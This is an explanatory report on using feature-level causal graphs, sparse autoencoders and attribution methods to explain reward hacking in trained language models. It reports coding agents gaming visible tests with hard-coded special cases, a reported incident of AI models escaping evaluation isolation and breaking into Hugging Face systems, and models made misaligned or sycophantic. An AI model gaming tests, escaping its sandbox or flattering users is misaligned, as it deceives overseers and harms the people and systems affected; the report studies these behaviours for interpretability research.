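# Feature-level causal graphs of trained agents as explanations of reward hacking

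## Reward hacking, trained policies and the parts of a feature graph

A feature-level causal graph maps part of the computation inside a trained neural network. Its nodes are patterns of internal activity, which researchers can often name, and its arrows represent the influence of one pattern on another. The graph ends in something the network does, such as producing the next word of an answer or making a move in a game. Such graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Researchers would like to use them to explain reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers measure reward, without doing the intended task.

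A good causal graph would show which patterns trigger the cheating and through which intermediate steps, and experiments on the network would confirm it. Few studies of reward hacking have produced such a graph. Most find a single internal direction that correlates with cheating and do not map any causal links.

### Reward hacking and failure to generalise

Suppose a language model is trained to write a function that squares numbers. Training rewards the model when the function passes two visible tests, which check that 3 gives 9 and 5 gives 25. A function that looks up 3 and 5 in a small table passes both tests without computing any squares. The score on the visible tests is the proxy reward, the one used in training. A large set of hidden tests could supply a gold reward, a fuller measure of the intended task that is not used in training. The lookup table gets full proxy reward but almost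 no gold reward.

Larger programs show the same split. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on long tasks, measures reward hacking as the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests. One generated system passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, although the held-out tests only combined features that the specification already listed. In a database task, an agent wrote separate code for each feature of the query language, and the program broke when a query combined several features.

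That measure is convenient but rough, since a weak programmer who isn't trying to cheat could also write code that works one feature at a time. *Countdown-Code* (2026) does not count passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones as evidence of hacking by itself. Its monitor looks for values copied from the visible tests or code that just returns constants. The measure can also miss hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which a coding agent exploited a heuristic that passed both the visible and the held-out tests because the test cases were poorly distributed. The two benchmarks also treat programs that fail the visible tests differently. *Countdown-Code* excludes them on the ground that they have exploited nothing, while *EvilGenie* allows that they can still be hacks.

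Reward hacking also differs from a shortcut that fails to generalise. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, attribute the difference to the feedback. In reward hacking, the objective is faulty, so a system can score well on it without doing the task. In misgeneralisation, the feedback may be correct throughout, but the system generalises from it to new situations in a way nobody intended. An agent that plays Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball is an example of misgeneralisation, because during training it does return the ball and win the points. The lookup table, by contrast, earned its reward without ever doing the task.

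OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists reward hacking among four patterns of misalignment behind an incident in July 2026. OpenAI models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got around their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. But in its technical report on the same events, OpenAI concedes that finding a hidden shortcut is sometimes what people want from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to draw the line between reward hacking and desired behavior during training.

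An agent can produce the same output by cheating, by attempting the task clumsily or by taking a legitimate shortcut. Test scores do not always distinguish these cases, which is one reason to look inside the network.

### From policy to features

A policy is the trained mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. For a language model, the observation is the text so far, and the policy gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training shapes the policy by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A frozen model's weights stay fixed, so researchers can run it repeatedly on the same prompt, change one thing inside it, and attribute any difference in the output to that change, provided they keep random sampling out of the comparison.

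The things they change are mostly activations: the numbers that the network computes on the way from a particular input to an output. Weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, while activations do not. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the activations at each token form a long list of numbers, or vector, which each layer updates by addition:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

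Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention part, $\text{Attn}_\ell$, brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms what is already at that position. Because every layer adds to a running total, one can ask how much each addition contributed to the final result, and most methods for drawing edges rely on this.

Some single neurons, the individual entries in the hidden part of an MLP, have a clear meaning, but many do not, which makes single neurons unreliable units for explaining behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), calls a neuron polysemantic when it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects behaviour connected with both. A neuron that is active for both test files and French cooking would not help explain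 why a model cheated on a test.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network represents its concepts along such directions, each neuron contributes to several concepts. This remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

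If the concepts lie along directions, directions are the better unit. In this field, a feature is a learned direction in a model's activations that is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature's activation predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation change the associated behaviour. Many published features have met only the first of these two requirements.

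Finding the directions is the job of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the frozen model. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, the sparse code, in which nearly all entries are zero. The decoder builds an approximation $\hat h$ of the original out of the few entries that remain:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

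The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ gives how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where the first term punishes a bad copy and the second punishes activity in the code. It would be more direct to count the active features, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the standard SAE penalises the sum of their sizes instead. A side effect is that it tends to report features as weaker than they are. Some later versions drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest entries.

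The difference $h-\hat h$ is the reconstruction error. The frozen model computes with $h$, not $\hat h$, so whatever the SAE failed to capture can still affect the action. A graph made only of named features omits this error.

An SAE produces directions without labels, so a person or another language model labels each feature after reading the inputs on which it is most active. Even a sensible label can mislead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. Similarly, a feature labelled "hard-coded answer" might not activate on the hard-coded answer under investigation.

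An SAE also describes activations at only one place. It can describe the state before or after an MLP layer, but not how the layer computes one from the other. A transcoder has the same structure of encoder, sparse code and decoder, but it takes an MLP layer's *input* and learns to reproduce the layer's *output*, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Neither kind of transcoder reproduces the computation done by attention.

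### Nodes, edges and interventions

The nodes of a feature graph are features, inputs (the tokens of a prompt or the pixels of a game screen) and outputs (the score of a possible next token or move). Each edge is an arrow from one node to another, with a number that estimates how strongly the first influences the second. Some graphs cover a single prompt, while others average over a set of examples that show the same behaviour. Most of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey explain the choice of one token. This is a problem for explaining reward hacking, because a rigged function may be hundreds of tokens long and the cheat may not be in any single token.

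What makes an edge causal is that it stands for the result of a possible experiment. The simplest such experiment is ablation: set a feature to zero, or to its average value, let the rest of the network run on, and see what changes. In symbols, the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h$ is the replacement value and $M$ is some number read off the output, for instance the score of the token that begins the cheat minus the score of the token that begins an honest solution. When the replacement value comes from a run on a different input, the procedure goes by the name of activation patching. Path patching is the version for edges: it changes only what one node passes to another and leaves the first node's other influences alone.

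An invented example shows why the distinction between nodes and edges matters. Suppose feature A is active when the prompt shows the expected result of a test, and feature B is active when the model is about to return a constant. A has activation 2. Each unit of A adds 0.5 to the score of the cheating token and 1.5 to the activation of B, and each unit of B adds 1 to the score. B therefore has activation 3, and the two features together add 4 to the score. Ablating A and letting everything downstream respond reduces B to zero and lowers the score by 4, which is the total effect of A. Ablating A while holding B at 3 lowers the score by only 1, which is the direct effect. The remaining 3 is the indirect effect through B. An experimenter who only ablated A would learn that A matters but not that B is involved.

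Real networks are more complicated. If B activated only above some threshold, a modest cut to A might switch B off, and the parts would no longer add up so neatly. There are also too many pairs of features to test each one by experiment, so most feature graphs rely on attribution, which uses gradients to estimate what an ablation would do.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, and observe whether the behaviour becomes more or less frequent. Steering is a popular test because it needs only one direction and no graph. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that makes language models refuse requests or stop refusing them, and warn that its success does not show that it is the only or complete way the model represents refusal. Similarly, a direction that makes test-cheating more or less frequent may be useful for controlling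 the behaviour without explaining how it arises.

Ablation can also mislead, most often by understating a component's role. When a network has two routes to the same action, removing one may change nothing. Researchers therefore test both whether a set of nodes and edges is necessary, meaning that the behaviour weakens without it, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when only that set keeps its normal activity. Faithfulness is how closely a graph, or the part of the model it keeps, reproduces what the full model does. According to Barez and colleagues, such a subgraph, which they call a circuit, typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

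### Two meanings of "causal graph"

"Causal graph" also has an older meaning in this area. Ward and colleagues draw diagrams whose nodes are variables in the training set-up, such as an agent's behaviour, a user's preferences and the feedback the user gives. Suppose a system that recommends content earns reward for "likes". One arrow runs from the system's behaviour to the user's mood and preferences, and another runs from those to the feedback. Ward and colleagues infer from this path alone that the system has an incentive to manipulate the user. The argument applies to any system in that position, whatever its weights. If such a diagram includes the network's internals, it shows them as a single node.

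The two uses come closest together in *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), which involves a causal graph, an SAE and reward hacking. *Causal Reward Adjustment* deals with a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a mathematical solution. A language model proposes steps, and a search procedure keeps the ones with the highest scores. Sometimes the scores are badly wrong. For example, a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5 received 0.973. The language model does not learn in this setup, so bad steps win because the search selects them.

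Song and colleagues explain the bad scores with a diagram of three variables. $X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ its score, and $Z$ some feature of style that has nothing to do with correctness, such as a stock phrase or the length of a step. Arrows run from $X$ to $Y$, from $Z$ to $X$ and from $Z$ to $Y$. That makes $Z$ a confounder, a common cause that ties certain reasoning to high scores whether or not the reasoning is sound. The standard remedy is backdoor adjustment:

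$$E[Y \mid do(X)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X, Z=z]\,P(Z=z)$$

In words, score the same reasoning under each possible value of $Z$, then average the scores according to how common each value is overall.

To find $Z$, Song and colleagues trained SAEs on the reward model and selected features whose activity differed sharply, by a t-test, between steps that were wrong but high-scoring and all other steps. They then set those features to a range of values and averaged the resulting scores. Across six pairings of language model and reward model, mean accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH dataset and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Intervening on the selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed those of normal steps. Intervening on randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either.

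The gains are modest but consistent, and the comparison with random features is evidence that the chosen ones matter to the score. These results don't test the diagram, because Song and colleagues drew its three arrows by hand, from an argument about how human annotators behave, and did not measure whether one SAE feature influences another. The t-test also doesn't establish that the features represent style. It compares wrong steps that scored well with everything else, so a feature that tracks the mathematical mistake itself could also pass.

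In a feature graph, as this report uses the term, we measure the arrows in the frozen model rather than assume them, and the measured effect of one feature on another can be zero. The graph describes only one trained model on particular inputs, and it cannot explain why training rewarded the behaviour.

How much a study explains depends on three things: whether it identifies the features that drive the behaviour rather than those merely active alongside it, how the researchers established the edges, if there are any, and whether interventions in the original model support the explanation. Edges may come from experiments, gradient estimates, calculations in a stand-in network built from transcoders, or assumptions. An edge calculated in a stand-in network is a prediction about the original model, and it could be wrong in size or even in sign. It remains unconfirmed until someone ablates or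 steers the feature in the original model and the cheating changes as the graph predicts.

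## Sparse feature circuits: finding nodes and edges with gradients

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate the effects of nodes and edges, which avoids testing every pair of features by experiment. They tried the method first on English grammar, where answers are easy to check, and then on a classifier that had learned to use an unwanted cue. Neither case involves a reward, but relying on an unwanted cue has something in common with reward hacking. Researchers at OpenAI have since applied the same kind of estimate to misbehaving models.

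### From a pair of inputs to a list of nodes

The method starts with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input). It also requires a metric $m$ that measures the behaviour of interest. For this pair, $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", so it is low for the singular subject and high for the plural one.

Marks and colleagues worked with two language models: Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 70 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. In each layer they attached SAEs to attention, to the MLP and to the running total $h$ that both of these add to, known as the residual stream. They trained the SAEs for Pythia themselves and took a published set for Gemma. Each SAE lets them rewrite an activation as

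$$h = \sum_i z_i w_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The right-hand side equals $h$ exactly, so putting it in place of $h$ leaves the model's output unchanged. But each feature now has its own place in the computation, where a researcher can change it or take a gradient with respect to it.

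The error $\epsilon$ is also a node, although its meaning is unknown. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. The software has to hold $\epsilon$ constant while it computes the gradient for a feature. Otherwise, any increase in $z_i$ would cause an opposite change in $\epsilon$ that cancels it, and every feature would appear to have no effect.

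The importance of a node $a$ is its indirect effect on the metric:

$$\text{IE}(m;a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a=a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The researchers run the model on "The teacher", set $a$ to the value it has on "The teachers", recompute everything downstream, and record how much $m$ changes. This effect is called indirect because the input acts on $m$ through $a$, but it covers every route from $a$ to the output, so it matches what the earlier example of features A and B called a total effect. If there is no natural second input, the researchers set $a$ to zero instead.

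Each exact effect requires its own run, and the Pythia SAEs have 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. The cheap substitute is attribution, in the version known as attribution patching:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(m;a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as $a$ starts to move from its original value. Multiplying it by the full change in $a$ gives a linear estimate of the effect. Two forward passes and one backward pass compute this estimate for all nodes at once.

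### Where a straight line goes wrong

An invented example about test-cheating shows what the estimate can get wrong. Let feature $a$ be active when the tests are visible in the prompt, with activation 2, and let feature $b$ be active when the model has enough information to understand the task, with activation 1. They feed two later features:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(1.5a - 0.5b - 1), \qquad d = \text{ReLU}(b - 0.2a)$$

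ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The metric is $m = 2c - d$, and a high value means the agent favours special-casing the tests over writing a general solution. With these activations, $c$ is 1.5, $d$ is 0.6 and $m$ is 2.4.

Ablating $a$ sets it to zero. The input to $c$ becomes negative, so $c$ is zero, while $d$ rises to 1. The metric $m$ falls by 3.4, to −1. At the starting point, each unit of $a$ adds 3 to $m$ through $c$ and 0.2 by reducing $d$. The straight-line estimate for removing two units is therefore a drop of 6.0 through $c$ and 0.4 through $d$, or 6.4 in all, which is nearly twice the actual drop.

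The first-order formula is inaccurate here because $c$ reaches zero when $a$ has fallen to 1, so removing the second unit of $a$ has no further effect on $c$. The formula extends the initial slope until $a$ reaches 0, as if $c$ could fall to −1.5.

Integrated gradients correct for this by taking the gradient at several points between the original value and the replacement, and averaging:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(m;a) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha}\nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

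In the example, the slope through $c$ is 3 for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so its average is 1.5. Multiplying by the distance of two units gives 3.0. The route through $d$ still contributes 0.4, so the total is 3.4, which is the true effect. The two match because the average slope of a curve without jumps, multiplied by the distance, always equals the exact change.

In practice, researchers average over a handful of points. Marks and colleagues use ten, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9, so the points include the replacement value but not the original. On that grid, $c$ is active at only four of the ten points, and the estimate for $a$ is 2.8, which is too low but much closer than 6.4. The correction also takes more computation, because nodes downstream of one another need separate passes.

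The researchers compared estimated effects with exact ones on 30 sentences and found that attribution patching was generally accurate. It failed mainly in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where it underestimated effects, the opposite of the error in the example. A gradient can understate an effect when a feature has to change by some amount before anything downstream changes. Integrated gradients gave much better estimates in these places, and the researchers used them to score nodes in their experiments.

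### Edges and thresholds

An edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $v$ needs a narrower question. Suppose $u$ takes its patch value while every node lying between $u$ and $v$ keeps its clean value. How much does $v$ change, and how much does that change in $v$ then alter the metric? The estimate multiplies three quantities:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(m;u\to v) = \nabla_v m\big|_{v_{\text{clean}}}\;\nabla_u v\big|_{u_{\text{clean}}}\;(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}})$$

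The first is the gradient of the metric at the downstream feature. The second is the gradient of the downstream feature with respect to the upstream one, with the nodes in between held constant. Otherwise, an influence that runs from $u$ to $v$ through a third node would appear twice, once in the arrow from $u$ to $v$ and again in the two arrows through the third node.

For the arrow from $a$ to $c$ in the example, the estimate is 2 × 1.5 × (−2) = −6.0. The minus sign means that ablating $a$ lowers the metric. The full set of effects looks like this:

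| Node or edge | True effect of ablation on $m$ | First-order estimate | Integrated gradients, whole path |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $a$ (tests are visible) | −3.4 | −6.4 | −3.4 |
| $b$ (task is understood) | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| $c$ (favours special-casing) | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| $d$ (favours a general solution) | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| $a \to c$ | −3.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| $a \to d$ | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
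| $b \to c$ | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| $b \to d$ | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

The published edge formula takes both gradients at the original values, without averaging along the path. If a graph used this formula for edges and integrated gradients for nodes, $a$ would have a total effect of −3.4, but its edge to $c$ would have a stronger effect of −6.0.

The researchers average each node's effect over all the examples and keep the node if the magnitude of that average exceeds a node threshold, $T_N$. They filter edges the same way with an edge threshold, $T_E$. They chose the thresholds by hand to keep the number of features that people had to label manageable. For one of the Pythia circuits, $T_N$ was 0.1 and $T_E$ was 0.01.

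Thresholds can change the explanation a graph gives. With $T_N = 1$ and $T_E = 0.5$, the example keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ but loses $d$, whose effect is only 0.6. The remaining graph shows visible tests encouraging special-casing and understanding of the task discouraging it, but no longer shows that understanding the task also supports a general solution. Averaging over examples can also remove a feature that raises the metric on half of them and lowers it on the other half, because the effects can cancel.

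If all the examples follow one template, the researchers count the same feature at the subject and at the verb as two nodes. For free-form text, they first add up a feature's effects over all positions, so each feature appears only once. A graph of a coding agent built by summing over positions would not show whether a feature mattered when the model read the tests or when it wrote the answer.

Attribution graphs instead compute edges in a substitute network made of transcoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) finds edges without using the model's gradients. It records feature activations while the model runs normally, then predicts each later feature from the earlier ones with a regression that sets most weights to zero. On benchmark circuits whose structure was known, this matched the accuracy of gradient-based methods with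 much less computation. The paper aims to recover which components depend on which, and does not claim to measure the causal effect of each edge. Two features may predict each other simply because the same texts activate both.

Edges found with gradients also need checking, especially because ablating one feature can change which others an SAE selects, as *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) documents. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating large attribution scores as a shortlist of candidate edges, then testing those edges with patching or ablation, which seems right.

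### What the grammar circuits keep and leave out

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject. The simplest kind was like "The parents are". The harder ones included distracting words, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", where the plural "managers" is closer to the verb "does" than the singular "athlete" is.

To measure faithfulness, they fixed every node outside a circuit $C$ at its average value and ran the model on sentences they had not used to find the circuit. The score is

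$$\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ is the metric when every node is fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's average behaviour on the metric, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with all its specific information removed.

About 100 nodes accounted for more than half of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 did in Gemma. Circuits made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because a single error node is an entire vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes greatly reduced faithfulness, while removing those of attention and the MLPs did less damage. The circuits' faithfulness therefore depended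 partly on error nodes, which nobody could interpret.

The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early layers mostly process particular words and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit. Leaving it out is reasonable for grammar, but for reward hacking the early part may be where the model detects that the tests are visible.

Completeness measures how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed and everything else remains, so the ideal score is 0. Ablating only a few feature nodes destroyed the models' performance on the task, even with all error nodes left in place, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Breaking a behaviour thus required far fewer features than reproducing it. Researchers who stop once an ablation has eliminated the cheating may have found only a small part of what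 produces it.

For sentences with a relative clause, the researchers labelled every feature in a small circuit by hand. Both models appeared to use two pathways. In one, features active on singular or plural subjects raised the score of matching verb forms. In the other, features that mark the start and end of relative clauses helped move information about the subject to the end of the clause. Gemma also had features that stayed active throughout a plural noun phrase, except on a singular distractor inside it.

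We would like an account like this for reward hacking, with intermediate steps that a person can follow. But the labelled circuits were small (86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma), and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

Human raters scored how readable the features and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. Random Pythia features averaged 52.8 and the most important features in a grammar circuit averaged 62.3, while the most important neurons for the same task averaged 30.2. The raters came from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues accept that a broader sample would probably have varied more.

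They also automated the search for behaviours to explain, by grouping pieces of text on which Pythia seemed to make predictions in similar ways. This produced thousands of circuits, most of them unlabelled. One group seemed to show a single behaviour, continuing a numbered list, but its circuit combined features for counting upwards in general with narrower ones that copy a number from a repeated pattern. A collection of hard-coded solutions could also involve several mechanisms, and a graph averaged over the collection would merge them into one circuit.

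### SHIFT: removing a cue by inspecting features

Marks and colleagues also used the circuits to repair a classifier that predicted from a short biography whether its subject was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could score perfectly on that data by using gender. The researchers tested the repaired classifier on a set it had not seen in training, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

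They left the language models frozen and trained only a linear classifier on one layer's activations, averaged over the text. For Pythia, they chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the ambiguous data. For Gemma, many layers did equally well on that data, so they used the balanced set to pick the layer whose classifier generalised worst. This choice left the most room for improvement and partly explains Gemma's poor starting score.

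The repair method, Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), has four steps. It first computes a feature circuit for the classifier's answers on the training data. A person then reads what each feature responds to and judges whether it is relevant to the task. SHIFT then zeroes the features judged irrelevant. Optionally, the linear classifier is retrained on the same ambiguous data, using activations from the ablated model.

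The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's. In Pythia, they rejected a feature that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and raised the score of words such as "husband" and "née", and kept one that was active on "nurse" and "RN". The table gives accuracies on the balanced set in per cent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

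| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
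| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The original classifiers had learned gender more than profession. SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence on gender, while ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect. In Gemma, SHIFT's ablation also made the classifier worse at predicting profession, but retraining raised its accuracy to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. This recovery is the most impressive result in the table because the classifier did not go back to using gender, even though gender still predicted the training labels perfectly during retraining.

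The researchers also tested a method that describes each biography by its similarity to 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Gemma, it reached 90.2% for profession and 86.7% for the worst group, well ahead of SHIFT before retraining, but somebody has to choose the words in advance with the profession in mind.

SHIFT needs no gender labels because it relies on a person to recognise the features that concern gender and decide that they should not count. That judgement did about as well as choosing features with gender labels, as the row for that method shows. However, the researchers made the judgement themselves, after building the gender cue into the data, and knew what they would find. So the experiment does not test whether someone unaware of the cue would have spotted it.

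*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes two of the original researchers, replaced the human judge with a language model. After the team adjusted the model's instructions on 60 hand-labelled examples, its agreement with the human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate at best for a familiar concept like gender. The team also tried a faster version without a judge, which selects features by their effect on a probe trained to predict gender. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, also selects features by their effect on a probe. This makes sense for comparing SAEs, but training a probe for gender requires already knowing that gender is the unwanted cue.

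SHIFT makes very little use of the circuit's edges. It uses the circuit as a list of important features, and the judge assesses each one from its own activity and its direct effect on the output. Karvonen and colleagues often got good results from a single, better SAE at one location, where there are no edges between features. SAE quality does matter. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reran SHIFT with SAEs specialised for rare concepts and raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining. After retraining, the advantage shrank to half a percentage point.

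### How close this is to reward hacking

Accuracy on the ambiguous biographies works like a proxy reward, and accuracy on the balanced set like a gold reward. The classifier does well on the proxy by relying on information its designers did not intend it to use. Marks and colleagues cite a related concern that models trained with human feedback may face situations where an overseer's approval and good behaviour predict reward equally well, so the training data does not separate the two.

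*IR$^3$* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting reward hacking, conjectures that the problem lies at the level of features, where the policy exploits spurious cues in the reward model to raise its reward without improving the quality of its answers. Gender in the biographies is a similar spurious cue. If the conjecture holds, examining the features that drive a decision and identifying those that should not affect it would be a sensible way to look for reward hacking too.

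The classifier's labels were all correct, though: each person marked as a nurse was a nurse. Under the distinction that Ward and colleagues draw, it therefore misgeneralised rather than hacked a reward, because it relied on the wrong cue despite getting correct feedback throughout training. The language model also stayed frozen while a linear layer was trained on its activations, so the training produced no new behaviour in the model. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself to favour actions that earn reward, and it may create or strengthen the features involved in a hack.

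Judging relevance would also be much harder. Gender has nothing to do with whether someone is a professor, so a feature for female names can be ablated without further thought. The invented feature $a$, which is active when tests are visible, is less clear-cut, because an honest programmer also reads the tests to work out what the function should do. Ablating $a$ would reduce the special-casing in the example, but in a real model it might also remove information needed for an honest solution. Whether the feature is harmful depends on what it leads to, so one has to follow the arrows from it to find out.

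### Scoring whole answers at OpenAI

A profession or a verb form can be given in a single label or word, but misbehaviour can extend over many tokens. To study such misbehaviour, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, applied attribution to complete answers. It used two models that sometimes behaved badly and sometimes well in response to the same prompt.

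Further training on inaccurate health information had made the first model misaligned far beyond health questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The second model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have. For each prompt, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled one bad answer and one acceptable answer from the same model. They collected 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second.

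They then asked how much each SAE feature had contributed to the bad answer. Let $L$ be the log-loss of the whole answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more probable. For feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the attribution is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t-\bar h)\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at a middle layer, $\bar h$ is its average over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $h_t$. The formula estimates how much less probable the answer would become if the activation along $d_i$ returned to its average. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active on the prompt and its activity makes the answer more likely. Averaging over tokens, subtracting the score for the acceptable answer and averaging over the pairs gives a single number per feature.

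The researchers point out an advantage of sampling both answers from the model under study. A gradient alone finds directions that *could* produce a given text, including ones that were inactive. Attribution also requires the feature to be active, so it comes closer to identifying what led the model to its answer. But the calculation is first-order, without integrated gradients, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that it is poor where the gradient changes much along the path. As written, it also covers only the prompt tokens, so a feature that became active only during the answer would receive no attribution.

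Another way to look for the causes of misbehaviour is to rank features by how much more active they are in a misbehaving model than in a well-behaved one. This requires a second model, and the features that differ most may not cause the misbehaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the top 100 features from this ranking and the top 100 from the attribution ranking, and tested them by steering. They subtracted each feature's direction in the misaligned model to see whether misbehaviour fell, and added it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether misbehaviour rose. GPT-5 graded the answers. In both studies, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. This supports using attribution to find causes, because steering directly tests the effects that attribution only estimates.

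The same feature came first in both attribution rankings. It was also the strongest feature for steering towards either problem. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The words most closely associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and heated political arguments activated it most. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

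The coincidence is striking but hard to interpret. GPT-5 described the answers steered with this feature as aggressive and incendiary, often with violent rhetoric. A model pushed into that tone may well be graded as misaligned, whatever usually makes it misbehave. The two percentages show that the feature can make behaviour worse. Its place at the top of the attribution rankings is separate evidence that it contributed to the original bad answers, but this evidence depends on the straight-line estimate.

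Neither model is a clear case of reward hacking. The first learned from false health information, and the account of its misbehaviour involves no flawed score. The second agrees excessively with users, which could earn reward from people who like to hear that they are right, but the study does not trace the behaviour to such a reward. The method could still be applied to reward hacking by collecting pairs of honest and hard-coded solutions to the same programming task and ranking features in the same way.

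Such a ranking would still list only nodes. In the OpenAI study, the researchers took all the features from one middle layer and drew no edges. Their result doesn't show what in the prompt activates the "provocative" feature, or whether that feature leads to bad health advice and flattery through the same later features.

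## Attribution graphs: edges computed in a replacement model

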